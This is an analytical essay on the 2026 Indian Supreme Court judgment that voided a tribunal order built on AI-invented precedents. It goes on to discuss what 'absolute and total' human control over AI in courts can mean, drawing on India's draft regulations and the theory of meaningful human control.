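# Absolute and total human control over AI in courts and tribunals: what it would mean and where it stops

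## The 2026 judgment that called for absolute and total control

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India declared that there must be "absolute and total control" over how AI is applied and used. Justices Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe were deciding *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), an appeal about an unpaid loan. A tribunal in Mumbai had put a company into insolvency and cited six earlier Supreme Court rulings to support its order. Three of those rulings do not exist, and the passages the tribunal quoted from the other three do not appear in them. The judges cancelled the order and sent the case back.

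Courts had already been using AI for some time. India's Supreme Court uses it to transcribe oral arguments and translate judgments, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), and courts in France, Austria and Greece use it too. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court published draft rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), which separate adjudicatory from administrative functions. An adjudicatory function, such as hearing an appeal, recording evidence or passing sentence, applies law to facts to determine someone's rights, liabilities, status or obligations. An administrative function is any other work of the court, such as registering a filing, listing cases for hearing or issuing a summons. An error in adjudication may lose a litigant the case, whereas an administrative error may delay it by some weeks. Legal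 research is hard to place in either category because a search doesn't decide a case by itself, but its results end up in the reasons for the decision. By the bank's account, the Mumbai tribunal went wrong in its legal research.

### The loan and the guarantee

A tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts that a statute empowers to decide one kind of dispute, often with a specialist sitting beside a lawyer. India's National Company Law Tribunal handles company and insolvency cases. In this case, its Mumbai bench had one judicial and one technical member, and the technical member wrote the order. Appeals go to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court.

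In December 2013 Jammu and Kashmir Bank opened a credit line of 2 billion rupees for Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, guaranteed repayment and mortgaged 196 acres of land at Gorai, in Mumbai. The following year the Bombay High Court approved two corporate restructurings, which moved the land first to an Essel subsidiary and then to another company, Pan India Infraprojects. When the bank renewed the loan in 2017, it asked this new owner for a guarantee, and its letter did not mention Essel's. The borrower stopped paying and admitted the default in March 2019. The bank then pursued Essel for about 870 million rupees, including interest. Essel replied that its liability had passed to the new owner with the land, and that the renewal letter had in any case released it.

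Under Section 7 of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, a lender that proves a debt and a default can have a company placed in insolvency. An outside professional takes over from the directors, and a moratorium stops lawsuits against the company. The tribunal ordered the insolvency on 28 August 2024, in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024). Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of the suspended directors, appealed. The appellate tribunal dismissed her appeal on 11 September 2025, mainly because clause 8 kept the guarantee in force through any merger of the guarantor. It also repeated the lower tribunal's list of six rulings.

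### Six rulings and what was wrong with them

A precedent is an earlier decision that a court treats as a reason for deciding a similar case the same way. In India, a Supreme Court precedent binds every court and tribunal below. All six rulings had that authority, or would have had it if real. At the hearing, Singh's counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the judges that the citations were fake and probably AI-generated, and the judges looked up each one.

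| Ruling as the tribunal cited it | What was wrong | What the tribunal used it to show |
|---|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* (2019) | Invented case | A guarantee survives a corporate restructuring |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* (2021) | Invented case | A petition can succeed without a stated date of default |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* (2022) | Invented case | A general power of attorney lets its holder start insolvency proceedings |
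| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* (2020) | Wrong citation: the reference belongs to a real case with another name; the paragraph is invented | A guarantee binds for as long as the debt is valid |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* (2015) | Real case, invented paragraph | Asking for more security does not cancel the first guarantee |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* (2018) | Real case, invented paragraph | A secured creditor keeps its rights when the property changes hands |

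The rulings in the right-hand column fit the dispute suspiciously well. Essel had raised a string of objections, and for six of them the tribunal cited a Supreme Court ruling directly on the point, each time in the bank's favour. The quotations are also odd, because five of the six refer to the Supreme Court in the third person ("The Court held that..."), which is how people summarise judgments but not how judges usually write them. These signs could have made a careful reader uneasy, but the reader would have had to check a law report to be sure.

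The bank swore in an affidavit that its counsel had not cited the rulings and that the tribunal had obtained them through its own research. The bank had an interest in clearing its lawyers, and the judges recorded the affidavit without testing it. The 2024 order does fit the bank's account, since all six rulings appear among the tribunal's own findings and none in its summary of the bank's submissions. The Supreme Court did not identify the tool or the person who used it, so it is an inference that the passages came from AI, though a good one that nobody contested.

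The appellate tribunal read the six names and copied them into paragraph 12 of its decision without noticing a problem. The judges observed that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" about precedents, and that authenticating every citation would be a hardship. But trust in lawyers may not explain this oversight. If the affidavit is right, no lawyer had vouched for these rulings, and the appellate tribunal was trusting another tribunal.

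### How a language model comes to invent a case

The judges left it to "engineers and scientists" to explain what causes such errors, but part of the explanation shows why the errors are hard to see.

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When asked for a ruling on corporate guarantees, it generates a likely-looking answer without looking anything up, unless someone has connected it to a database of judgments. This method suits citations poorly because a model can easily reproduce their regular form (two parties, a year, a volume, a page), but that form doesn't show which page belongs to which case. For a much-cited case, the model may produce the correct reference with a paragraph that no judge wrote, which would explain the *Canara Bank* entry.

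The result is usually called hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or invented. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the common failure as fluent language with too little grounding in the input, in retrieved evidence or in relevant knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation. In the first stage of training, a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones of the same form will, statistically, produce some false ones. Later stages fail to correct this because most of the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than answering "I don't know" whenever *p* is above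 zero. Kalai and colleagues proposed changing how existing tests are scored, and wrote in September 2025 that hallucinations persisted even in the best systems. The Mumbai order is a year older than that, so its quotations came from a tool of 2024 or earlier.

An invented ruling reads as well as a real one, so reading more attentively gives a court only limited help. A court can expose the invention through verification, which means checking the output against an authoritative source before relying on it. In this case, that meant opening six law reports.

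### The argument for control

In their first paragraph, the judges announce a "resolve to adopt AI technology in aid of adjudication". Their first example is Garfield Law, which the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised in 2025 as the first purely AI-driven law firm, and which had reportedly won a county court order for an unpaid fee. Before authorising the firm, the regulator established that the system would be unable to propose case law, that it would act only on steps the client had approved, and that named solicitors would be responsible for everything it produced.

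The judges wrote that courts have absorbed other technologies without trouble because those were aids, whereas AI is also "an alternative to our own thinking, reasoning and even decision making". A judge who uses a typewriter or a video link still has to do the reasoning, but a program that supplies reasoning on request lets the judge avoid doing it.

The judges next argued that people find comfort in delegation, and that if they make a habit of delegating thought they lose the capacity for it. They held that the ability to tell right from wrong and truth from falsehood comes from training and experience rather than birth, and that it needs continual practice, which they called *saadhana*, a term for disciplined and usually spiritual effort. They offered no evidence that judges who use AI lose this ability, and the Mumbai order proves little either way. Somebody accepted six rulings without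 opening them, which could have been the settled dependence the judges feared or ordinary haste.

The demand for control follows directly, in the fifth paragraph, and the judges explained what they meant by it. Control "lies in being two steps ahead of its application", and in choosing deliberately when and where to apply AI. On this account, people exercise control mostly before they use AI. Catching a false citation afterwards is different, and it is slow. The order stood for 22 months before anyone set it aside. The questions that the English regulator put to Garfield Law are closer to the judges' idea of control, although the judges did not make that connection.

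The judgment's most quoted sentence states a need, but the judges then conceded that a court order cannot meet it. Judicial orders and declarations will not resolve the matter, they wrote, "but only ... Public Policy and enforceable Rules and Regulations", and such regulations were already under discussion. Justice Narasimha heads the committee that drafted them, as Supreme Court Observer noted. In the judges' view, even rules would not be enough unless lawyers and judges were willing to apply the technology with care.

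The judgment also describes two different objects of control. In the first paragraph, the judges assert "total and absolute control over adjudication" and call for a human in the loop throughout, the usual term for a person who must review AI output and has the final say. In the fifth paragraph, the control is over the use of AI. A court could have either kind of control without the other. It could have humans make every decision while knowing little about the software its staff use, or it could license each program strictly while its judges sign whatever comes out.

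The operative part of the judgment is narrower than its rhetoric, which compares invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands at Bhopal in 1984. The judges held that a decision relying on invented precedents is void, even if they played only a small part in it. They called it misconduct for an advocate to cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them, and a serious lapse for a judge to rely on fake ones. They also told the Bar Council of India to draw up guidance and penalties for lawyers. They stated that the ruling has no bearing on "the rightful use of AI", so a judge in India who used AI to summarise files before the judgment could continue to do so afterwards.

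The judges expressed no view on who was right about the loan and asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. The tribunal took 53 days. On 24 August 2026, in *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), two different members put Essel into insolvency a second time. They worked from the clauses of the guarantee and the precedents that the parties had argued over, and they reached the result that the invented rulings had supported. The false citations had apparently not led the first bench to the wrong answer, but they had corrupted the reasoning that Essel was entitled to receive and contest.

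### Other judges in 2026

Several of India's most senior judges made similar demands in the same months, though none in terms as sweeping. On 23 June, nine days before the judgment, Chief Justice Surya Kant told his Russian counterpart in Moscow that AI may organise information, translate and transcribe, but "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion", according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026). At a meeting with a German federal judge on 26 August, he said that AI may augment judicial reasoning but "cannot substitute judicial conscience", The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026) reports. In November he rejected a ban, the simplest form of control, as neither practicable nor wise because it would drive the use of AI underground, where institutions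 could hardly guide or examine it, according to Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026).

Justice N. V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court said on 12 September that AI can be part of the justice system and can find patterns across hundreds of cases that people would miss. But it "cannot be the decision-maker" in an individual case, he said, as IANS reported in *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). This is a looser limit than the one the Chief Justice set in Moscow. A program that graded the strength of each side's evidence and left the verdict to the judge might be allowed under Justice Anjaria's wording, but it would plainly break the Chief Justice's limit.

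Agreement on the principle also allows proposals that seem to contradict it. On 21 November, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the same Supreme Court called for round-the-clock AI courts to grant divorces by mutual consent (Roy, 2026, *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*). He said that India has more than 50 million pending cases and that judges should not spend their time on "completely non-adjudicatory exercises". Yet a divorce changes two people's legal status, and the Supreme Court's own draft regulations treat determining anyone's status as adjudicatory work.

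## What "control" can mean, and what "absolute" and "total" add

The Supreme Court of India claimed control over adjudication in the first paragraph of its judgment and over the "application and usage of AI" in the fifth. Both phrases are too broad for a court to know what it would have to do. Deciding whether to buy a translation program, for example, requires a different power than stopping a clerk from relying on it for a witness statement. Control has at least four forms, and the draft regulations of June 2026 include a provision on each.

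| Control over | What it consists of | What India's draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Power to decide which AI tools enter a court and for which tasks | The authority responsible for AI in each court must approve uses in writing (regulation 19) |
| Use | Power to govern who uses an approved tool in a particular case, and how | A nominated officer supervises the tool and may accept, modify or reject its output (regulation 40) |
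| The decision | The judge's own determination of the outcome and of the reasons for it | Only judicial officers have the ultimate authority over law, fact and justice (regulation 4) |
| The tool | Power over a system's data, behaviour, updates and supplier | Suppliers must document the model and let court officials inspect it (regulation 46) |

The judges wrote about the decision in their first paragraph and about adoption and use in their fifth, but they did not ask for control over the tool.

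A court can have one kind of control and lack another. Suppose a High Court approves a program for finding precedents, and a clerk starts asking it which witness sounds more believable. The court controlled adoption but has lost control over use. If the clerk instead uses the program only to find precedents, but the supplier replaces the underlying model with a cheaper one that makes more mistakes, the court controls adoption and use but not the tool. The contract terms in the draft forbid a supplier to use court data to modify a model without approval, but they do not mention modifications that use other data. In both situations, a judge who reads the whole file and ignores the program keeps control over the decision.

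Who holds the control also matters. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes China's "smart courts", where AI drafts decisions in simple cases and detects procedural errors in judges' decisions. Such a system can give a court administration considerable control over how its judges work. An individual judge may end up with less control if they have to explain any departure from the draft to whoever reads the error reports. Control by administrators and control by judges are both human control, but only the judge's own determination counts as control over the decision.

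### Total control and absolute control

The judges used the two adjectives together in the first and fifth paragraphs, in reverse order the second time, and defined neither. They can mean different things. Total control covers every tool, task and person. Absolute control has no exceptions, and nobody can override it.

The judgment's rule on invented precedents is absolute but not total. It has no exceptions, but the judges confined it to material presented or relied on as a court precedent, so it would apparently not cover an invented fact in an AI summary of the evidence. The draft regulations are closer to being total without being absolute. They apply to every judicial and administrative function of every court, tribunal and statutory commission in India, but regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax most provisions for a particular court or system by recording reasons, provided that the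 draft's general principles still hold.

In practice a court can only approach total control. The draft leaves out general-purpose software unless it contains or depends on AI, so an ordinary word processor comes under the rules when an update adds a writing assistant, and the court may not notice. Coverage also depends on the date, because the Chief Justice of each High Court would choose when the regulations start there and could choose different dates for different provisions.

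Absolute control is easier to achieve with a narrow rule. Regulation 20 lists nine prohibitions and calls them "absolute and non-derogable". The ban on risk scoring (giving a person a score that estimates their future behaviour) has no exceptions. Some of the others contain exceptions, so they are absolute only in the sense that no official can waive them. For example, nobody may use personal data to train an AI system without prior approval, and nobody may use AI to monitor people in court unless a law authorises it.

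"Absolute" control over the decision could mean that no machine can overrule the judge. A court can have this simply by giving AI output no legal force, though human appeal judges could still overturn the decision. This is a modest form of control, since a judge with the last word can still approve everything the AI proposes. "Absolute" could also mean that nothing except the judge's own mind shapes the outcome. No judge has ever had that kind of control, because judges have always depended on lawyers to select the arguments, clerks to prepare the papers and interpreters to convey what witnesses said. It can't be a sensible demand, because it would condemn most of what courts did before AI.

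Absolute control over the tool looks out of reach for any court that uses a large language model. Inspection rights and contract terms reduce the number of surprises, but even a model's developers cannot predict everything it will produce. A court could try to make its control both absolute and total by banning AI outright. Chief Justice Surya Kant has objected that a ban would drive use underground. The court would then have an absolute and total prohibition without absolute or total control over how AI is actually used.

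### Signatures, vetoes and humans in the loop

A judge's signature shows who answers for a decision, but not who made it. Regulation 8 of the draft makes only the officer who decides with AI's help accountable, and that officer may not use hallucination or an opaque system as an excuse. This is a sound rule for allocating blame, but a judge can be fully accountable for an order she never understood.

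A veto adds the power to refuse, but somebody or something else has still framed the choice. A judge with a veto over a finished draft can accept it or start again, and accepting is easier, especially at the end of a long day. She also cannot veto what she doesn't see, such as an argument the program left out.

In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that European Union ethics guidelines distinguish a human in the loop, who is actively involved in the process, from a human on the loop, who has a more limited role. In the weakest form of the second arrangement, a person steps in only when something signals a problem. That could work when a recording system stops recording, but it would not have helped in Mumbai, because an invented ruling triggers no warning.

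Regulation 3(1)(zb) of the Supreme Court of India's draft defines human in the loop as a governance process in which AI outputs must undergo "mandatory human review, supervision and verification" and a human must at all times hold the final decision and the responsibility for it. Requiring verification makes this definition stricter than the usual one. The members of the Mumbai tribunal had the final say over their order, which is enough to meet the usual definition but not the draft's, because nobody seems to have checked the law reports.

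Of the four kinds of control, this definition secures human control over the decision, at least as a matter of authority, and part of the control over use, since somebody has to review each output. It doesn't secure control over adoption or the tool, because a person can conscientiously review the output of a program that no court ever tested. The definition also refers to "a human" rather than a judge, so a clerk could satisfy it, although regulations 4 and 20 require a judge to decide.

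The judgment calls for a human in the loop "at every stage". The draft is less demanding, making this mandatory for adjudication, sentencing and other higher-risk uses. Elsewhere, regulation 8 treats administrative tools as verified once court officials have certified them as reliable, and it lets the responsible officer waive verification by recording reasons. It is unclear how this exception fits with a definition that makes verification mandatory. Presumably the absolute prohibition prevails where a judge is adjudicating. The wording may still change, since the Hindi-language news site Jagran was still describing the rules as a draft in late November 2026.

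Experiments can test whether people in the loop catch errors, but there is also doubt about whether a judge is the right person for the role. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, examined the European Union's AI Act, which requires institutions to have competent and trained people oversee high-risk systems. A judge in this role reviews each output and overrides it, disregards it or defers to it. Banks found the task too big for judges alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over such systems and that dedicated bodies should share the responsibility. Both conclusions make sense once control over the decision is separated from control over the tool. A judge can control the decision in her own courtroom, but controlling the tool takes engineers, contracts and access to the system.

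### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should remain in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives such a theory, with two necessary conditions.

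The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Using conditionals borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, they explain that if the relevant facts or reasons were different, the system's behaviour would be different too. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

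Something similar could happen in a court if a program that drafts orders on late appeals recommended refusing nearly all of those filed without a lawyer, because most such appeals failed in the past. Its record might look good for months. To test for tracking, the court would have to change only the relevant fact. It could add a good excuse, such as two weeks in hospital, to the same unrepresented litigant's appeal and see whether the draft order changes.

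The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so that nobody meets the condition. The same gap can easily arise in a court. The supplier's engineers might know that a research tool sometimes invents rulings but assume that judges check, while the judge accepts responsibility for her citations but believes that the tool copies them from a law report.

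On this account, a person can be in control without operating the system or being near it. For instance, a pilot ought to find out before take-off whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. The Indian judges' idea of being "two steps ahead" is much the same. People can also gain control by changing the surroundings. For example, a city can give self-driving cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet a cyclist. The English regulator similarly made sure that Garfield Law's system could not propose case law.

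In *Human Control Over Autonomous Robots*, Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the idea of meaningful human control from weapons and surgical robots to judges. The idea needs adjusting for a court, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as operators. A sentencing program that faithfully followed a justice ministry's wishes might therefore be under meaningful human control, even though it would seriously breach judicial independence. In adjudication, the reasons have to be legal ones, as the judge assigned to the case understands them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad ends, so a program that faithfully followed a prejudiced judge's wishes could meet their standard.

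The account also doesn't fit easily with the word "absolute". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) finds it unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant control to be all-or-nothing. But they write of setting a reasonable threshold for reliability and of expecting more responsiveness in health care than in a shop, which suggests that control is a matter of degree. A court would then decide how much is enough for each task.

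### Five test cases

Assume in each of these cases that the court has properly approved the tool for the task, so that it has control over adoption.

A judge who signs a draft judgment without reading it has determined neither the outcome nor the reasons, so she has lost control over the decision, although she kept the authority to reject the draft. If the rules required her to review it, the court has also lost control over use. The court may still have excellent control over the tool. Meaningful human control may survive too, because both of its conditions seem to hold if the program responds to the right facts and the judge knows how often it errs and accepts the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot blame the coin afterwards. They designed their account for tasks that people may hand over, such as driving.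 Courts have held that a judge may not hand over judgment, so meaningful human control is not enough in adjudication.

In the next case the judge decides first and has AI write the reasons. She controls the outcome, but it is harder to say whether she controls the reasons. The difficulty under the tracking test is that the program would have produced equally fluent reasons had she decided for the other side, so the text responds to her instruction and perhaps not to the law. Zoltán Turbék, an independent expert on AI regulation, holds that the reasons for every decision must be the judge's own intellectual product, which rules this practice out. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which is about AI-assisted research in ethics, offers a more lenient test: whether the person directing the AI understood the text and endorses it as their own. A judge who checked and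 rewrote the draft could pass. But judges sometimes discover while writing that they cannot justify a conclusion, and a judge who starts from a finished text has fewer chances to discover this.

The third judge is more careful. She asks for a summary of a 900-page file, checks every sentence of it against the documents, finds no error and decides the case herself. The summary left out a letter showing that the claimant had known about the defect for years. She formally controlled the decision, but in substance she decided a different case from the one in the file. She followed the rules in using the tool, but checking the sentences in a summary cannot reveal what it omits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the act, such as wanting a two-page summary by noon, and distal reasons, which are the wider purposes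 behind it, such as deciding fairly. A system can fully satisfy the proximal reasons and still fail the distal ones. India's draft specifies separate checks for transcripts and translations, but for summaries it has only the general requirement of supervision and verification.

Software that orders the hearing list doesn't reduce the judge's control over her decisions, but it takes away her control over when she hears each case. A tenant whose application to stop an eviction is heard the week after the eviction has lost in practice, even though no judge ruled against him. The draft counts listing as administrative, so a certified tool could produce lists that nobody reviews one by one. The court then has little control over use and has to make up for it with control over the tool. A registrar who set the priorities, knows how the software applies them and answers for the results could have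 meaningful human control without approving any of the lists. A program that sorted only by filing date would fail the tracking test here, because it wouldn't move up a case that suddenly became urgent.

In the last case, a witness says in her own language that she did not stop the men from coming in, but the AI translation is that she let them in. The judge doesn't know the language. She weighs the evidence herself and writes her own reasons, so her control over the decision looks complete, but part of what she weighs is the program's choice of words, which she cannot verify. Only a person who knows both languages can, so that person, not the judge, is the human in the loop. The draft requires a human to verify that translations of written legal documents are accurate and faithful to the original. Its list of permitted translations does not include spoken testimony, which would need separate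 approval. A judge who relies on a human interpreter also depends on someone else's understanding of the testimony, though counsel can at least ask the interpreter about a doubtful word.

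## Arguments for human control that do not depend on accuracy

An argument for human control that rests only on AI inventing precedents weakens as models improve. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects machine-made decisions to prove at least as reliable as human ones eventually. But in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture in Sydney, Vos (2026) argues that courts should not impose such decisions on anyone who has not consented.

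*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) sets out a standard reply from people who favour machine decisions, which is that the objections show only that everyone has a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. An argument for human control answers this reply only if it would still hold against a program that decided every case correctly. At least five arguments may meet this test, and they do not all support the same kind of control.

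### The reasons that moved the court

Few people dispute that a court that takes away someone's house must tell him why. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that judges ordinarily account for their decisions by giving reasons, and that having to give them curbs arbitrary decisions (Webber Wentzel, *The right to a human judge*). The argument for human control also requires that the stated reasons be the ones that actually led to the decision, because a party who appeals against a pretext leaves the real ground unchallenged. Its last premise is that generated text may not give the real reasons. As Paar (2026) observes in *404 Justice Not Found*, AI can present the facts, summarise the evidence and state the law just as a judge would, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the reasons are real.

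Cox makes the second premise more precise. She separates operative reasons, the features and logic that produced a decision, from justificatory reasons, which would make it right. An explanation is "aligned" when the two match. Suppose a court says it refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings, when it actually refused because of his address. Another defendant who missed two hearings but has a better address is released. The stated reason gives nobody any guidance, and the court has not treated like cases alike. According to the argument Cox examines, modern machine learning can fail to give an aligned explanation in two ways. The system's rules may be too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow, or an expert may identify a statistical relationship without seeing why it should matter.

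But judges often decide first and compose their reasons afterwards, and some sign drafts that their clerks wrote. Cox's own objection goes further because it applies even to honest judges at their best. Imagine a judge who is unsure whether to read a statute by its wording or by its purpose. She leans slightly towards the wording, which favours the landlord. But if purpose is the right guide, evicting the tenant would be a grave wrong, while refusing the landlord would at worst be a small one. She may therefore rationally rule for the tenant. In her published reasons, she will then argue from the statute's purpose and leave out that she thought this reading less likely to be right. Cox concludes that if people want aligned explanations, human judges can't supply them either.

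One reply is a less demanding argument, based on authorship. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira holds that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on a justification that is specific to the case and open to review, and that a human judge has written and can defend. The judge doesn't have to report every thought she had, but she must give reasons that she will defend when someone challenges them. The judge in the eviction case can do that, and so can one who has worked through a clerk's draft and made it her own. A judge who pasted in generated text without working through it cannot. De Oliveira would therefore let AI support judges' decisions but not replace them.

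He also claims that statistical systems, however accurate, can never supply such a justification because their outputs are correlations rather than reasons about the case. This claim is less convincing, because a language model can write a paragraph about clause 8 of the Essel guarantee. An appeal court can test that paragraph as easily as one that a judge wrote, although the model can't be held responsible for it.

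The comparison with clerks has some public support. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* reports that Brian Flanagan and colleagues ran a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya and found that people saw an AI clerk's influence on outcomes as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. Still, a judge can ask a clerk why she left out an argument and usually learn something about what she did. A model will also answer, but its answer may be plausible without reflecting what the model did.

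The argument from reasons supports human control over the decision, and also control over the use of AI where a judge might have it write the draft. Where the law requires a judge's reasons, the support is absolute, because reasons that no judge holds cannot meet the requirement. The argument does not apply to decisions that courts announce without giving reasons, such as jury verdicts and many routine procedural orders.

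### Someone who answers for the decision

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals* describes accountability as explaining decisions and demonstrating that they are independent, impartial and based on evidence. Accountability also requires somebody to correct mistakes and face consequences. For judges, this usually means appeals and discipline, since many legal systems protect them from being sued. A program can't face consequences, so a person has to. The argument also assumes that a person can fairly answer only for what she could have changed; otherwise, it would be enough for a person to sign the order.

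Vos says that any lawyer who lets false material go out under their own name deserves the sanctions that follow, whether it came from a pupil, an assistant or a language model. That is fair for a citation, which anyone can look up, but harder to defend for a recommendation about how to decide a case. Vos himself argues that economic and time pressures will inevitably lead a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to approve them. If she had a month of 160 working hours to deal with them, she would have less than ten minutes for each, including the time to read the file. She would take the blame for errors she had no real chance to prevent, while the people who designed and bought the system would take none. The researcher Ben Green, whom Cox quotes, wrote that assuming human oversight is effective creates "a false sense of security" in adopting algorithms.

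This is a good objection to relying on a signature, but it doesn't show that courts can do without accountability. It leaves a court with two honest options: give the judge enough time, the full papers and real freedom to depart from the recommendation, or hold other people responsible for the parts she couldn't influence. India's draft regulations make only the deciding officer accountable, even though other officials approve the tool and a supplier maintains it. It would be fairer to make each of them answer for their own part.

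Accountability therefore supports all four kinds of control, but different people need them. The judge needs control over the decision and over her own use of the tool, the officials who approve the tool need control over its adoption, and the engineers who maintain it need control over the tool itself. In each case, the argument establishes only a strong presumption in favour of human control. A state can answer for an automated system as a whole by publishing its error rate, reopening cases and paying compensation, and for parking fines that may be enough. It seems too little for a prison sentence, because a prisoner can reasonably demand an answer from whoever decided to imprison him, and a published error rate doesn't give him one.

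### Appointed judges and the suppliers of their tools

The argument from lawful authority begins with constitutional texts. South Africa's Constitution gives judicial authority to the courts, allows any suitably qualified "woman or man" to be appointed as a judicial officer, and requires appointees to swear an oath. The law firm Webber Wentzel infers that litigants there have a right to a human judge. In July 2026, Justice Opperman took a similar view in Johannesburg in *FJL v TGO*, an appeal over an order that kept two children in their private school. The judgment under appeal had cited one nonexistent authority five times. He wrote that if he had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", he would have found a breach of the right to be heard by a court and of the judge's oath. The remark does not bind other courts, since he made no finding that AI had written the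 judgment.

Other lawyers reach the same conclusion from other texts. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Vos thinks AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. In Brazil, Maciel derives a constitutional right to be judged by a human from the natural judge principle, which requires the law to settle in advance who has the power to decide a case.

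This argument may well settle what existing law requires, but it doesn't show what the law ought to be, and legislators can change the law. Vos says that replacing human judges would need legislation, which implies that legislation might allow it. An argument that could still hold after such a change has to explain why the people who wrote the constitution were right to entrust judging to particular persons, and the usual explanation is judicial independence.

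The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes a principle that a judge must be independent of "all sources of power or influence in society", including commercial interests. Whoever chooses a tool's data, instructions and default settings has some influence on every judgment that relies on it, so a supplier or a ministry can acquire a share of judicial power that nobody gave it. Gentile (2026) similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* that automation exposes courts to the "ordering power of technology", which then shapes judicial power.

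The danger is clearest when the state is a party to the case. An interior ministry that supplied the program for summarising asylum appeals would influence how judges saw the ministry's own cases. Gentile also notes that several governments, including Poland's, have changed their judicial systems in ways that strengthened political oversight of judges. A government with such aims could achieve some of them less visibly by changing a program's settings.

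Influence can be unintentional. Vos points out that the most widely used language models come from the United States, work best for English speakers and may rest on American or New York law. An Indian judge who asked one about corporate guarantees might receive an answer based on New York law but phrased in Indian legal terms.

Courts have always depended on outsiders. Commercial publishers choose which judgments to report and write the summaries that judges read first, and search software ranks the precedents. Hardly anyone thinks that this makes the judgments unlawful. The best reply is that this influence is easier to see than an AI program's. A law report prints the same text for every reader, and a lawyer who distrusts the summary can read the full judgment. An AI program may generate a summary for one judge in one case, so a consistent slant shows only when somebody compares many summaries.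 A supplier could also tilt thousands of judgments in the same direction with a single update.

These are differences of degree, and ranked search results already share some of them, but the degree can matter. A publisher that supplies a case summary influences one step in a judge's reasoning, while the supplier of a drafting program may influence most of the steps. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, describes his alarm on reading in March 2026 that some judges were using a program called Learned Hand to help draft their rulings.

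The argument from lawful authority supports human control over the decision, and in the courts that support is absolute until the law changes. The argument from independence supports control over adoption and over the tool itself, which the other arguments mostly don't address, but it creates only a strong presumption. A court can use software written by others, as it uses law reports printed by others, but it must be able to inspect a tool, refuse an update and change supplier. It should also be reluctant to accept a tool from anyone who appears before it as a party.

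### The attention of a person who can be persuaded

A party to a case has a right to be heard, which means more than having a machine process her documents. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that "proper consideration" is an integral part of a fair hearing. The argument for human control also assumes that considering a party's submissions means being open to changing one's mind because of them, and that only someone who understands the submissions can do that. If both assumptions are true, a party whose case goes to a machine has had no hearing, even if she wins.

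The claim about understanding is the hardest to prove. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, concede that it seems to rest on "little more than philosophical intuition". They cite tests in which meaningless phrases cut some reading programs' accuracy from over 75% to 7%, but those programs date from 2017 and are weak evidence about current models. Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, focuses on consciousness. He suggested that the absence of any conscious experience could make law "inhuman", Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*.

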